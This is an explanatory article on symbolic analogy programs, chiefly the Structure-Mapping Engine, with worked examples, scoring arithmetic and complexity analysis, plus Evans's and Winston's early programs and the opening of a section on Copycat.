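# Symbolic Analogy Engines: the Structure-Mapping Engine, Copycat and Their Neural Successors

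## What an analogy program is given and what it returns

Symbolic analogy engines are computer programs that make analogies by comparing explicit descriptions of two situations. Each description is a list of statements in a formal notation, and the program works out which parts of one situation correspond to which parts of the other. Researchers have written such programs since the 1960s, some to test theories of human reasoning and some to let machines apply old knowledge to new problems. The two best known date from the 1980s. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner, compares descriptions that a person or another program prepared in advance. Copycat, by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, solves puzzles about strings of letters and builds its descriptions while it looks for the analogy.

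Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity between systems of relations. The same relations hold within two sets of things, which need not resemble each other. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to drive something else. They differ in size, shape and substance, but this doesn't weaken the analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, used the example to argue against the idea that an analogy improves with the number of features two things share. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 is closer to 2 than to 200, because only the doubling matters.

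An analogy takes a familiar situation, called the base (some authors write "source"), and applies it to another situation, called the target. A mapping is a set of correspondences between parts of the base and parts of the target. When a teacher explains the atom by comparing it to the solar system, the solar system is the base, the atom is the target, and the mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. It also pairs relations, matching the sun's attraction of the planets with the nucleus's attraction of the electrons.

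Early work dealt largely with a smaller kind of problem, the proportional analogy: "A is to B as C is to what?" French (2002), in *The computational modeling of analogy making*, considers Walter Reitman's Argus probably the first computer model of analogy. Argus had to complete "bear is to pig as chair is to what?" from four choices: foot, table, coffee and strawberry. The format fixes in advance that A corresponds to C and B to the missing term, so the solver has to find one relation between A and B and apply it to C.

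A comparison between two whole situations comes with no such guide. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system must work out which things correspond, which facts about the sun are irrelevant (its heat, its colour), and what the comparison adds to their knowledge of atoms. According to Gentner, research turned towards these larger analogies in the 1980s, partly because of experiments on how people apply a solution from one problem to another. Mitchell's (2021) review, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, excludes single-relation examples such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The two kinds of analogy overlap, though, because a proportional analogy between drawings or letter strings can have many parts on each side, and those parts then need a mapping of their own.

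### Retrieval, mapping, inference, evaluation

French illustrates the steps of an analogy with a mistake he made in 1973, when he first walked into a European bathroom. The room reminded him of American bathrooms. This step is retrieval, which finds a base in memory for a given target. He matched the sink to an American sink and the towel rack to an American towel rack, which is mapping. One porcelain object with a drain and two taps puzzled him, and he concluded that it must be the toilet. This is inference, which carries something known about the base over to the target. The fourth step, evaluation, came too late, because he learned that the object was a bidet only after he had acted on his conclusion.

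*Understanding analogical reasoning* (Hall, 1986), a survey of the programs that existed by then, adds a consolidation stage to this process, in which the reasoner stores what it learned from the analogy. French, Hofstadter and David Chalmers wanted the process to include building the descriptions.

Most programs model only some of these stages. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, confined SME to mapping and to what follows directly from a mapping. The user or another program supplies both the base and the target. SME then returns one or more mappings, each with a set of candidate inferences and a structural evaluation score. Candidate inferences are statements that hold in the base and that the mapping suggests for the target. Other programs have to test whether an inference is true of the target and useful to the reasoner. SME computes the score from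 the shape of the match alone, so a high score is no evidence that an inference holds, and Falkenhainer and colleagues call the inferences surmises.

### Predicate notation

SME's input uses a notation from formal logic. A predicate is a symbol, by convention an English word in capitals, that represents a property of a thing or a relation between things. The things follow in brackets and are called the predicate's arguments. LIQUID(water) means that the water is liquid. PUSH(a, b) means that a pushes b, and PUSH(b, a) means the reverse, so the order of the arguments matters.

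An entity is an object, a substance or a constant, such as a beaker, water or the number zero. An attribute is a predicate with one argument, like LIQUID. A relation has two or more arguments, which may be entities or whole statements. A function can also take one argument, but unlike an attribute, it is neither true nor false. PRESSURE(beaker) names a quantity, as "the height of the tower" does. A statement about that quantity puts the function inside a relation. For example, GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) means that the pressure is higher in the beaker than in the vial.

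Telling attributes from relations by counting arguments takes some judgement. LARGE(x) implicitly compares x with a standard, since a large star and a large mouse differ in size, but Gentner treats it as an attribute because the standard lies outside the situation being described. LARGER-THAN(sun, planet) is a relation because both of the things it compares are part of the solar system.

Since a relation can take statements as arguments, one statement can sit inside another. The order of an item measures how deep this nesting goes. Entities have order 0, and the order of any other item is one more than the highest order among its arguments:

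order(P(x₁, …, xₙ)) = 1 + max(order(x₁), …, order(xₙ))

Take CAUSE[PUSH(a, b), COLLIDE(b, c)], which states that a's pushing b causes b to collide with c. The calculation runs from the inside out:

- a, b and c are entities, so each has order 0.
- PUSH(a, b) has order 1 + max(0, 0) = 1, and so does COLLIDE(b, c).
- The whole CAUSE statement has order 1 + max(1, 1) = 2.

CAUSE is a higher-order relation, meaning a relation whose arguments are themselves statements. (Logicians use "order" differently, for what the variables of a logic may stand for.) If the statement is drawn as a tree, with CAUSE at the top, PUSH and COLLIDE below it and the entities at the bottom, the order is the height of the tree. Order matters because higher-order relations connect other relations into systems, and Gentner's theory gives priority to mapping connected systems over isolated facts. Gentner named this preference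 systematicity.

The same terms distinguish analogy from other comparisons. Another star system like ours shares both attributes (a yellow, medium-sized star) and relations (planets that revolve around it), which Gentner called literal similarity. An atom shares the relations but few or none of the attributes, so comparing it to the solar system is an analogy. A sunflower that looks like the sun shares only attributes with it, which is a case of mere appearance. In Gentner's view, an analogy gradually becomes a literal similarity as the two systems share more attributes in addition to their relations.

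### The two flow descriptions

The running example in the 1989 paper compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing along a bar from coffee to an ice cube. The complete input to SME, in predicate notation, was as follows.

| | Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | water, beaker, vial, pipe | heat, coffee, ice-cube, bar |
| Flow | FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice-cube, heat, bar) |
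| Difference that drives the flow | GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice-cube)) |
| Cause | CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) | none |
| Difference in size | GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | none |
| Attributes | LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

The heat description has no CAUSE statement. It lists the difference in temperature and the flow of heat as two separate facts, and nothing connects them. A reader who knows some physics fills the gap without noticing. SME has no knowledge beyond the two lists, so for the program the connection is missing until the analogy supplies it. By matching the relations that the lists share, SME pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat and pipe with bar. It then returns this candidate inference:

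CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice-cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice-cube, heat, bar))

In words, the coffee's higher temperature causes the heat to flow. The inference happens to be correct physics, but SME obtained it by substitution. The label CAUSE has no causal meaning for the program, and any other word would work as well if it had the same place in the notation.

Some of the other statements support a worse analogy. Water and coffee are both liquids with flat tops, so a comparison by attributes would pair them. SME also finds this mapping but gives it a lower score. The difference in diameter, like the difference in pressure, is a GREATER relation between two functions and could match the difference in temperature equally well, but only the pressure difference is part of the CAUSE statement.

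The person who wrote the lists also made several decisions before SME ran. They gave both situations a relation named FLOW, with its arguments in the same order: the source, the destination, what flows, and what it flows through. They represented heat as an entity that moves from place to place, as water does. In the 1989 program, functions with different names can match, as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE do, but relations match only if their names are identical. If the heat description had used CONDUCT instead of FLOW, the two relations would not have matched.

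### One fact, two encodings

Even a single fact about a single object can be encoded in more than one way. The fact that a block is red can be written as an attribute, RED(block), or with a function and a constant, COLOR(block) = RED, where the equals sign is a relation with two arguments. The two forms are logically equivalent.

SME treats RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED differently. It ignores RED(block) unless the attribute is part of some higher-order structure, and even then RED can match only RED. The second form contains a relation (=), which is what an analogy maps, and a function (COLOR), which can match a function with another name. COLOR(block) = RED could therefore correspond to TEMPERATURE(oven) = HOT, with the block matched to the oven and red to hot. SME could not find this correspondence if the same two facts were written as RED(block) and HOT(oven).

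Falkenhainer and colleagues pointed this out themselves. They assumed that a reasoner holds a given piece of information in only one of the two forms at a time. Gentner had already argued in 1983 that logic permits many encodings of a fact and that a psychological model should use the one that reflects how people think about the subject. This rule is sensible for a psychologist who has independent evidence of how people think, but without that evidence the modeller has to guess.

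Guessing how to represent a word is harder when the word is an ordinary one. Mitchell's example is "bridge". In a description of the Golden Gate Bridge, it could be an attribute of the structure, an object with its own attributes, or a three-place relation linking the structure to San Francisco and Marin County. Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders, which looks like a two-place relation. A three-place relation does not pair with a two-place one, so a structural matcher could find nothing in common between the two uses, even though most listeners see the point immediately.

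The level of detail in the descriptions also affects what a program can match. A program might be given the story of Icarus as just the label GREEK-MYTH, or as a statement that melting wax caused a fall. Two stories labeled only GREEK-MYTH and NORSE-MYTH share no predicates, but if their descriptions include every movement of every character, they share many trivial ones. Falkenhainer and colleagues suggested running SME repeatedly, making the descriptions more or less abstract each time, until it found a match of useful size.

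### Evans's figures and Winston's stories

The best-known analogy program of the 1960s took input much closer to raw drawings. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) presented ANALOGY, which solved intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Evans typed in each figure as a list of dots, straight lines and arcs with their coordinates. The first half of the program divided the figure into separate objects and computed the relations between them. For instance, it judged one object to be inside another if a line drawn from the first object to the edge of the picture crossed the second an odd number of times.

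In Evans's worked example, figure A shows a small rectangle inside a triangle, with a dot above both. The program's description amounts to INSIDE(rectangle, triangle), ABOVE(dot, triangle) and ABOVE(dot, rectangle). Figure B has no dot, and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle, which gives LEFT(rectangle, triangle). The second half of ANALOGY turned the difference into a rule that removes the dot and moves the inner object from inside the outer one to its left. It then searched for versions of this rule that would also turn figure C, a Z inside another shape with a dot above, into one of the answers.

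ANALOGY rejected two of the five answers because they required a different number of objects to disappear or to stay. The other three yielded six candidate rules, each a version of the original with some details left out. ANALOGY selected the rule that kept the most detail, and so chose the answer in which the Z stands to the left of the shape that had enclosed it. Everyone Evans consulted gave the same answer.

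Evans had not yet run his 1964 program, ANALOGY, on a complete test with published scores, but he estimated from selected problems that it could solve 15 to 20 of 30 questions. The median score for college-preparatory students on such tests ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth, so this would have put the program close to the level of high-school students. ANALOGY could also revise its descriptions to a small extent. On a problem where the first change was vertical and the second horizontal, its basic method failed, but the program succeeded after substituting LEFT for ABOVE. This is an early form of re-representation, which means changing a description so that a better mapping becomes possible.

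In Hall's terms, ANALOGY covered only elaboration, the construction of the match. The test supplied the base and the target. The program built its own relational descriptions, but from relations that Evans had chosen. French notes that it had no knowledge of what the figures were, so it treated a square as no closer to a rectangle than to a letter of the alphabet.

Patrick Winston moved from figures to stories and physical systems. His *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* (1979) gives the examples of learning Ohm's law, which relates voltage and current in a resistor, from knowledge of water pipes, and answering questions about *Hamlet* from knowledge of *Macbeth*. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of Winston's 1980 paper on the same work, the program stored each character, act and relation in a story as a frame, a record with named slots. For "John killed Sam with a knife because he hated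 him", a CAUSE link joined the frame for the hating to the frame for the killing. In predicate notation this is CAUSE(HATE(John, Sam), KILL(John, Sam, knife)), a second-order statement like the one about pushing and colliding.

Winston's matcher considered every possible mapping between the frames of two stories. It gave a mapping a point whenever two slots with the same name held the same value, values that the mapping already paired, or values from a common class, and it chose the mapping with the most points. A later version, which Hall describes, could also reason from the match. Suppose the program has a description of *Macbeth* in which a weak man with a greedy wife turns evil, and a teacher asks whether a weak man with a greedy wife in a new story is likely to be evil. The program applies the causal links from *Macbeth* to the new story, answers yes and stores a general rule for later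 use.

French sees this work as anticipating Gentner's theory, since causal relations guide the match. It also had the weakness that the RED and COLOR example shows on a small scale. Furcy objected that Winston's method had no real way to determine what was important in the earlier story, and that the relevance of a mapping seemed to depend on how someone had described the input.

ANALOGY, Winston's programs and SME are symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to statements made of named symbols. A connectionist program is a network of simple units joined by weighted links, and the activity spreading among the units produces its answer. A statistical method learns numerical patterns from many examples, such as text or images, and uses those patterns to answer.

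## The Structure-Mapping Engine: matching by shared relations

Winston's matcher only counted agreements, so a dozen unrelated ones could outscore a single chain of causes. Gentner's structure-mapping theory specifies which items in two descriptions may correspond and which permitted mapping is best. SME implements the theory as an algorithm, which Falkenhainer and colleagues described in enough detail for a reader to work through the water and heat example by hand.

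### The constraints on a mapping

The items that a mapping pairs can be entities, functions applied to entities, or whole statements. The theory puts four constraints on the pairs:

1. One-to-one mapping: if b pairs with t, then b pairs with nothing else in the target, and t pairs with nothing else in the base.
2. Parallel connectivity: if P(b₁, …, bₙ) pairs with Q(t₁, …, tₙ), then b₁ pairs with t₁, b₂ with t₂, and so on up to bₙ and tₙ. (For a relation such as AND, the order of the arguments doesn't matter.)
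3. Identical relations: two relations, or two attributes, can pair only if they have the same name. Functions with different names can pair if this allows a larger statement to match.
4. Systematicity: of the mappings that satisfy the other constraints, the best is the one that aligns the largest connected system of relations, especially a system with higher-order relations in it.

One-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity make up structural consistency, which SME always requires. Systematicity is only a preference, so SME allows a mapping without any higher-order relations but usually ranks it low.

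Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate structural consistency with a two-sentence analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The base is CHASE(Fido, Fluffy) and the target is CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky). The two relations have the same name, so they can pair. Parallel connectivity then pairs Fido with Fluffy, since both do the chasing, and Fluffy with Squeaky, since both are chased.

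Fluffy appears in both the base and the target, so Fluffy matches itself exactly as an object. But pairing Fluffy with itself would break the one-to-one rule twice, because the base's Fluffy already corresponds to Squeaky and the target's Fluffy to Fido. A matcher that started from the most similar objects would pair Fluffy with itself and then could not align the two chases.

The rule matters when the program draws an inference from the analogy. Suppose the base also includes the fact that Fluffy hid because Fido gave chase. Replacing each name with its partner gives the inference that Squeaky hid because Fluffy gave chase. If Fluffy corresponded to itself, the inference would be that Fluffy hid because Fluffy gave chase. If Fluffy corresponded to two animals, the program would have two possible names to substitute and no basis for choosing between them.

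Paul Kline did not accept the one-to-one rule, and his program RELAX allowed several items to match one. He argued that in a comparison of baseball's National and American Leagues, the National League's pitcher should match both the American League's pitcher and its designated hitter. Falkenhainer and colleagues replied that these are two analogies, one about defence and one about offence, and that SME can return both. Separating the analogies keeps substitution well defined, but another program then has to combine them.

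Systematicity also differs from earlier criteria for what matters in a comparison. Winston's work concentrated on causes and Jaime Carbonell's on plans and goals, whereas Gentner's preference doesn't refer to any particular predicate. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, defend this choice by asking where a list of important predicates would end. If CAUSE were given extra weight, then perhaps PREVENT, ENABLE and HAMPER should be too, and spatial relations might matter more than any of them for a task like navigation.

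### Fourteen match hypotheses

In the water and heat example, only the water description has a CAUSE statement. Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with rules that also match attributes, to show more of the algorithm.

SME first compares each statement in the base with each statement in the target and records a match hypothesis whenever two have the same name. This produces five match hypotheses: FLOW matches FLOW, LIQUID matches LIQUID, FLAT-TOP matches FLAT-TOP, and the one GREATER statement about heat matches two GREATER statements about water, one about pressure and the other about diameter. The CAUSE statement has no match.

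The program then works downwards from these five pairs to their arguments. It adds four hypotheses under the GREATER pairs, matching PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE twice and DIAMETER with TEMPERATURE twice. Five pairs of entities at the bottom bring the total to 14: beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar and water–coffee. SME never pairs beaker with heat, because no two matching statements have them in the same position. Winston's matcher began with the entities, and with four on each side it would have had 24 complete pairings to consider.

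SME then gives each hypothesis a conflict set, which lists the other hypotheses that cannot join it in a mapping without breaking the one-to-one rule. The conflict set of water–coffee contains water–heat, which also uses water, and beaker–coffee, which also uses coffee. A hypothesis that matches statements also inherits the conflicts of the pairs beneath it. LIQUID–LIQUID depends on water–coffee, whereas FLOW–FLOW depends on water–heat and beaker–coffee, so no mapping can contain both LIQUID–LIQUID and FLOW–FLOW.

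SME also deletes any hypothesis whose arguments have no match. This removes many bad pairs early, such as an IMPLIES statement with eight levels of nesting paired with one that has two.

Finally, SME combines the hypotheses into mappings. Five hypotheses have no hypothesis above them: the two GREATER pairs, FLOW, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. Each begins as a separate fragment, along with everything beneath it. SME first joins fragments that lie under the same statement in the base. The water description's CAUSE statement covers both the pressure difference and the flow, so SME joins those two fragments. It then joins any other compatible fragments, such as LIQUID and FLAT-TOP, to produce three mappings.

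### The score arithmetic

SME scores each match hypothesis and adds up the scores within a mapping to get the mapping's structural evaluation score. The article lists only some of the individual scores, but readers can calculate the rest from the rules it gives.

| Match hypothesis | Pressure mapping | Diameter mapping | Attribute mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER (pressures) – GREATER (temperatures) | 0.65 | | |
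| PRESSURE(beaker) – TEMPERATURE(coffee) | 0.712 | | |
| PRESSURE(vial) – TEMPERATURE(ice-cube) | 0.712 | | |
| FLOW – FLOW | 0.79 | | |
| beaker – coffee | 0.932 | 0.932 | |
| vial – ice-cube | 0.932 | 0.932 | |
| water – heat | 0.632 | | |
| pipe – bar | 0.632 | | |
| GREATER (diameters) – GREATER (temperatures) | | 0.65 | |
| DIAMETER(beaker) – TEMPERATURE(coffee) | | 0.712 | |
| DIAMETER(vial) – TEMPERATURE(ice-cube) | | 0.712 | |
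| LIQUID – LIQUID | | | 0.79 |
| FLAT-TOP – FLAT-TOP | | | 0.79 |
| water – coffee | | | 0.865 |
| Total | 5.99 | 3.94 | 2.44 |

One scan of Falkenhainer and colleagues' article misprints the winning total as 6.99. The eight scores add up to 5.99, which is the total in the copy that Forbus's research group distributes.

SME gives a hypothesis 0.5 in evidence if it pairs two relations or attributes with the same name. It gives 0.3 if the two statements also have the same order, and 0.4 if their arguments look able to match. Each hypothesis also passes 80% of its score to the pairs directly beneath it. SME combines two amounts of evidence a and b by the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so more evidence raises a score but never takes it above 1.

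From the top down, the calculation for the pressure mapping goes like this:

- The GREATER pair has 0.5 for its name and 0.3 for its order: 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. (The 0.4 for arguments is missing, apparently because PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE have different names.)
- The FLOW pair has all three amounts: 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.79.
- PRESSURE(beaker)–TEMPERATURE(coffee) receives 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 from GREATER and has 0.4 for its arguments: 1 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.712.
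- Pipe–bar receives 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632 from FLOW and has no other evidence. The same goes for water–heat.
- Beaker–coffee receives 0.632 from FLOW, 0.570 from the pressure pair and 0.570 from the diameter pair: 1 − 0.368 × 0.430 × 0.430 = 0.932.

SME implements systematicity through this downward flow of evidence, without any step that measures how connected a whole mapping is. Entities with roles in several matching relations, such as the beaker, score higher than entities that share a single property.

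In this example, though, pressure beats diameter because SME first joins fragments that share a statement in the base. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that the FLOW match is also consistent with the diameter mapping, but SME leaves it out because it has already merged FLOW with pressure. If SME had added FLOW to the diameter mapping, along with water–heat and pipe–bar, the total would have been 3.94 + 0.79 + 0.632 + 0.632 = 5.99, tying with the pressure mapping. CAUSE adds nothing to either score, since it has no match in the heat description and so no evidence to pass down.

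This order of merging also sets up the inference. SME looks for statements in the base that the mapping only partly covers. The CAUSE statement is one, because both of its arguments have matches in the target but the statement itself does not. SME copies it, replaces each part with its counterpart, and produces the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. The diameter and attribute mappings produce no inferences.

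When a statement mentions an entity that has no counterpart, SME invents a placeholder. If the heat description had lacked the FLOW statement, SME would have inferred a flow as well as a cause, with "something like water" and "something like a pipe" in place of the water and the pipe. Scientists have done the same, and Forbus and colleagues cite the example of caloric, a fluid that physicists once supposed must flow when heat does.

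### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's best-known example tests the algorithm on descriptions with more structure. In the solar system description, the sun has more mass than the planet and attracts it, and these two facts together cause the planet to revolve around the sun. The sun is also hotter than the planet, and gravity, which depends on the two masses, causes the attraction. In the atom description, the nucleus has more mass than the electron, and their opposite charges cause the nucleus to attract the electron. The electron revolves around the nucleus, but the description gives no cause for this.

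SME found three mappings. The best scored 6.03 and paired the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It also matched the difference in mass between the sun and the planet with the difference in mass between the nucleus and the electron. From this mapping, SME inferred that the mass difference and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

The next mapping scored 4.04. It paired the same entities but matched the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass. Falkenhainer and colleagues say it scored lower because temperature and mass are different functions, so the pair starts with less evidence, and because nothing else in the solar system description depends on the temperatures. They add that if the target were a home heating system, the temperatures would be the useful part of the base. The third mapping, a jumble that matched the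 sun's mass with the electron's, scored 1.87.

The winning inference agrees with the textbook analogy, but the same rules can produce incorrect physics. The statement that gravity causes the attraction should also carry over from the solar system, because the attraction has a match in the atom but its cause does not. This inference is wrong because the attraction in an atom is electrical. The atom's description gives the right cause, but SME can't detect the mistake because it treats GRAVITY and OPPOSITE-SIGN as unrelated names.

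### Removing the identical-relations rule

Structural consistency is part of SME's core, but the rule that relations must have identical names is in a separate file that users can replace. This allowed Falkenhainer and colleagues to measure the rule's effect. They wrote a "free-for-all" set of rules that paired every predicate with every other, and every entity with every other, regardless of name, type or number of arguments. The only remaining restriction was that commutative predicates, whose arguments can change places, could match only each other.

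In the water and heat example, the number of match hypotheses rose from 14 to 74 and the number of mappings from 3 to 26. Four mappings tied for the highest score, 3.71. Two extended the pressure mapping and two extended the diameter mapping, and all four contained absurd additions, such as matching the beaker's diameter with the coffee's being a liquid. One inference was that the coffee's liquidness is greater than the ice cube's diameter.

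The same rules solved several puzzles about whether two abstract networks have the same shape, so the matcher still worked. But shape alone was not enough to identify a sensible analogy. In SME's input, only the names of the relations indicate what a statement is about, and without them the program aligns any two statements with similar shapes.

The tie is weaker evidence than the large number of mappings, because the free-for-all rules also changed the scoring. They gave every pair the same starting score of 0.2, so the experiment doesn't separate how the names affect which pairs form from how they affect which pairs win. The increase from 14 hypotheses to 74 doesn't depend on the scores. Falkenhainer and colleagues concluded that a matcher needs some test of meaning, but that the test need not be as strict as requiring identical names.

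### The cost of finding a mapping

Finding the best match between two structures is a form of graph matching, for which exact methods can take exponential time in the size of the input. Most of the 1989 algorithm avoids this. For descriptions of n items, comparing every item in the base with every item in the target takes on the order of n² steps, and working out the conflicts takes about as long. The final stage, in which SME merges fragments into every possible complete mapping, can take exponential time.

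The worst case is a description with no structure. If the base and target each have n statements of the form MALE(x), any base statement can match any target statement, and no higher-level statement limits the choice. There are then n factorial complete mappings, which is 24 for four statements and more than 3.6 million for ten. At the other extreme, if one large statement covers everything in both descriptions and its parts match, there is only one mapping and nothing to merge.

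Speed therefore depended more on how the descriptions were organised than on their length. The examples in the article took a few seconds each, but Kline's baseball comparison, which used a long list of separate facts such as who is male and who bats, would have taken hours. The researchers cut one comparison of physical processes from 53 minutes to 34 seconds by giving the description more structure.

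In 1990 Forbus and Dan Oblinger gave up the search for every mapping and introduced a greedy merge. Current versions of SME first collect the match hypotheses into kernels. A kernel is a consistent match between two statements together with everything beneath it. The program then builds mappings in these steps:

1. Sort the kernels by score.
2. Start a mapping with the highest-scoring kernel.
3. Go down the list, adding each kernel that is consistent with the mapping so far.
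4. Start again with the best kernel not yet used, and stop after three mappings or when a new one scores less than 80% of the best.

The program also still joins kernels that share a statement in the base before it merges anything else. An early mistake can spoil the result because the merge never removes a kernel it has added. Suppose the top kernel scores 10 and conflicts with four others that score 4 each and are compatible with one another. The first mapping will score 10, although the four together would score 16. SME would find the better mapping on its second pass. Forbus and colleagues report that they have not seen this pattern in real descriptions. The failures they have seen came from descriptions, including some of diagrams, with many large kernels that conflicted with one another.

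In the first test, on 56 analogies, the greedy merge found the same best mapping as the exhaustive one in 52. Tijl Grootswagers later wrote his own versions of both and found that they agreed 87.5% of the time on artificial pairs of structures and 99.89% of the time on pairs of plays. His percentages aren't directly comparable with the first result, because he counted a mapping as correct if it had the highest score, whereas Forbus and colleagues required the identical mapping.

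The saving is large. In *Supplemental Material*, a technical companion to the 2017 article, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues calculate the running time of each step. Two descriptions of n items can produce at most about n² kernels. Sorting k kernels takes on the order of k log k operations, which comes to n² log n when k = n², since log n² is only twice log n. No other step takes longer, so the whole algorithm is O(n² log n). With ten times as many items, the worst case takes somewhat more than a hundred times as long.

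Forbus and colleagues checked this against 5,843 comparisons from five modelling projects: geometric analogies, odd-one-out puzzles, thermodynamics problems, physics problems and moral dilemmas. Some descriptions had more than 400 expressions, while the largest discussed in the 1989 article had 71. For physics problems, the number of match hypotheses averaged 2% of the theoretical maximum and the number of kernels 0.5%. For the geometric analogies, which are much smaller, the figures were 32% and 15%.

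Running time also grew roughly as the formula predicts. In four of the projects, n² log n accounted for over 90% of the variation, though the thermodynamics project contributed only four comparisons. For the moral dilemmas, it accounted for only a little over 36%. Forbus and colleagues suggest that no formula based on size alone could predict the time exactly, because the work depends on how much the two descriptions overlap. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues released the program's source code, the examples and the timing data in *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4*.

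### Ubiquitous predicates and minimal ascension

The test of identical names can allow too many matches. A solved thermodynamics problem contains many equations, and each one is a statement with the predicate =. Every equation in the base therefore matches every equation in the target, and nearly all of these matches are useless. The equations can't be dropped, because they are what a student would want to carry over to a new problem.

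SME deals with this by treating some predicates as ubiquitous. Two statements that share only a ubiquitous predicate, such as = or AND, do not start a match. They can still match if they are arguments of larger statements that match. Without this rule, the number of match hypotheses rose by an average of 183% for the thermodynamics problems and 34% for the physics problems. The rule made no difference for the moral dilemmas, where AND was the only such predicate and seldom appeared more than once in a description.

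The modeller must judge which predicates are ubiquitous in a domain, and could abuse this by changing the list for each example until the right answer appeared. Forbus and colleagues therefore require one list for the whole domain. They also never allow CAUSE or IMPLIES on the list, however common they are, because these predicates connect other relations into larger structures.

Requiring relations to have identical names also rules out too many matches. Gentner and Forbus give the example "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred." The two verbs differ, but a listener can see both as cases of pursuing. A principle that Falkenhainer called minimal ascension allows two different relations to match if they share a close category in a hierarchy of concepts. In its first version, the evidence for such a match decreased exponentially with the distance between the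 two relations in the hierarchy.

SME applies minimal ascension only to relations that are arguments of statements it has already matched. Suppose the heat description had used CONDUCT in place of FLOW, and a hierarchy listed both as kinds of transfer. No statement in that description takes CONDUCT as an argument, so SME would never compare it with FLOW, and the match would still fail. Adding a CAUSE statement with CONDUCT as an argument would lead SME to compare the two, but then the heat description would already contain the fact that the analogy was supposed to supply.

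### Purpose and new information

The psychologist Keith Holyoak objected to a matching stage that ignores the reasoner's goals. In his account, those goals guide both the choice of a base and the mapping. Falkenhainer and colleagues answered that people understand analogies when they have no problem to solve, and sometimes notice similarities irrelevant to their purpose. A matcher that required relevance could not explain this. They preferred to let goals influence what the reasoner retrieves before matching and which results it keeps afterwards.

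Later versions also give goals a limited role in the mapping. A program that uses SME can require or forbid a particular correspondence. For example, someone who reads that the atmosphere warms the Earth like a greenhouse has to pair the atmosphere with the glass. SME enforces such constraints by excluding the kernels that violate them before the merge begins.

The 1989 version of SME had separate rules for analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance, so the user had to choose the kind of comparison in advance. SME now always tries to match attributes as well as relations, and the resulting match shows which kind of similarity is present. Forbus and colleagues made the change because people often come across a similarity without knowing which kind it will be.

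SME can also extend a mapping when new facts arrive, as happens when a problem solver derives one result after another. It matches the new facts and adds whatever is consistent with the existing mapping. If the early facts were misleading, it can discard the mapping and merge the kernels again from the start, but the program using SME has to decide when to do so.

### Scoring the mapping and the inference

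The scoring rules have changed too. In the 1989 calculation, the score for pairing beaker with coffee included evidence from both the pressure match and the diameter match, though no mapping can contain both. Without the diameter evidence, the score would have been 0.84 instead of 0.93. The current program takes evidence for a pair from the highest-scoring statement above it and ignores any other statement that conflicts with that one.

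It also weights depth far more heavily. Each match begins with a tiny score, 0.0005 if the names are the same and 0.0002 if they differ, and passes eight times its score to the pairs below, so evidence now grows on the way down instead of weakening. Earlier versions capped each score at 1. In large, deeply nested descriptions, many of the lower pairs reached that cap and so had the same score.

The 1989 program scored mappings but not inferences. SME now gives every candidate inference two scores of its own. Support measures how much of the mapping the inference depends on, using the same downward flow of evidence. Extrapolation measures how far the inference goes beyond the mapping:

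extrapolation = score(outside) / (score(outside) + score(inside))

Here "inside" means the parts of the inference that already have a match, and "outside" means the new parts. The value would be 0 if nothing were new and 1 if nothing had a match, so every real inference falls between 0 and 1.

The water and heat example shows why the scores are useful. The 1989 program carried over only statements that contained a matching statement. By default, the current program also carries over statements connected to the mapping only through shared entities. It would infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube because the beaker is wider than the vial. This inference has little support, since it depends on two pairs of entities, and both the comparison and the diameters are new. The inference that the temperature difference causes the flow is better supported, since it contains all the matching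 relations and only CAUSE is new.

Forbus and colleagues say more support is always better, but the right amount of extrapolation depends on the task. Someone looking for a new theory may want an inference that goes far beyond what the two situations are known to share, while someone comparing two familiar cases will usually want one that stays close to it.

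## Copycat: building the description while making the analogy

Copycat's input is only three strings of letters, rather than the ready-made descriptions that SME compares. While it looks for the mapping, it also has to work out which letters belong together, how they relate and which facts about them matter.

In a typical letter-string problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what ijk changes to. The base is abc together with its change to abd, and the target is ijk. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, report that almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as replacing the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet. Other rules also fit the example, such as turning the last letter into a d, which gives ijd, changing every c to a d, which leaves ijk as it is, or replacing the whole string with abd. Few people suggest these answers, and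 even those who do find them less convincing than ijl.

### Why letters

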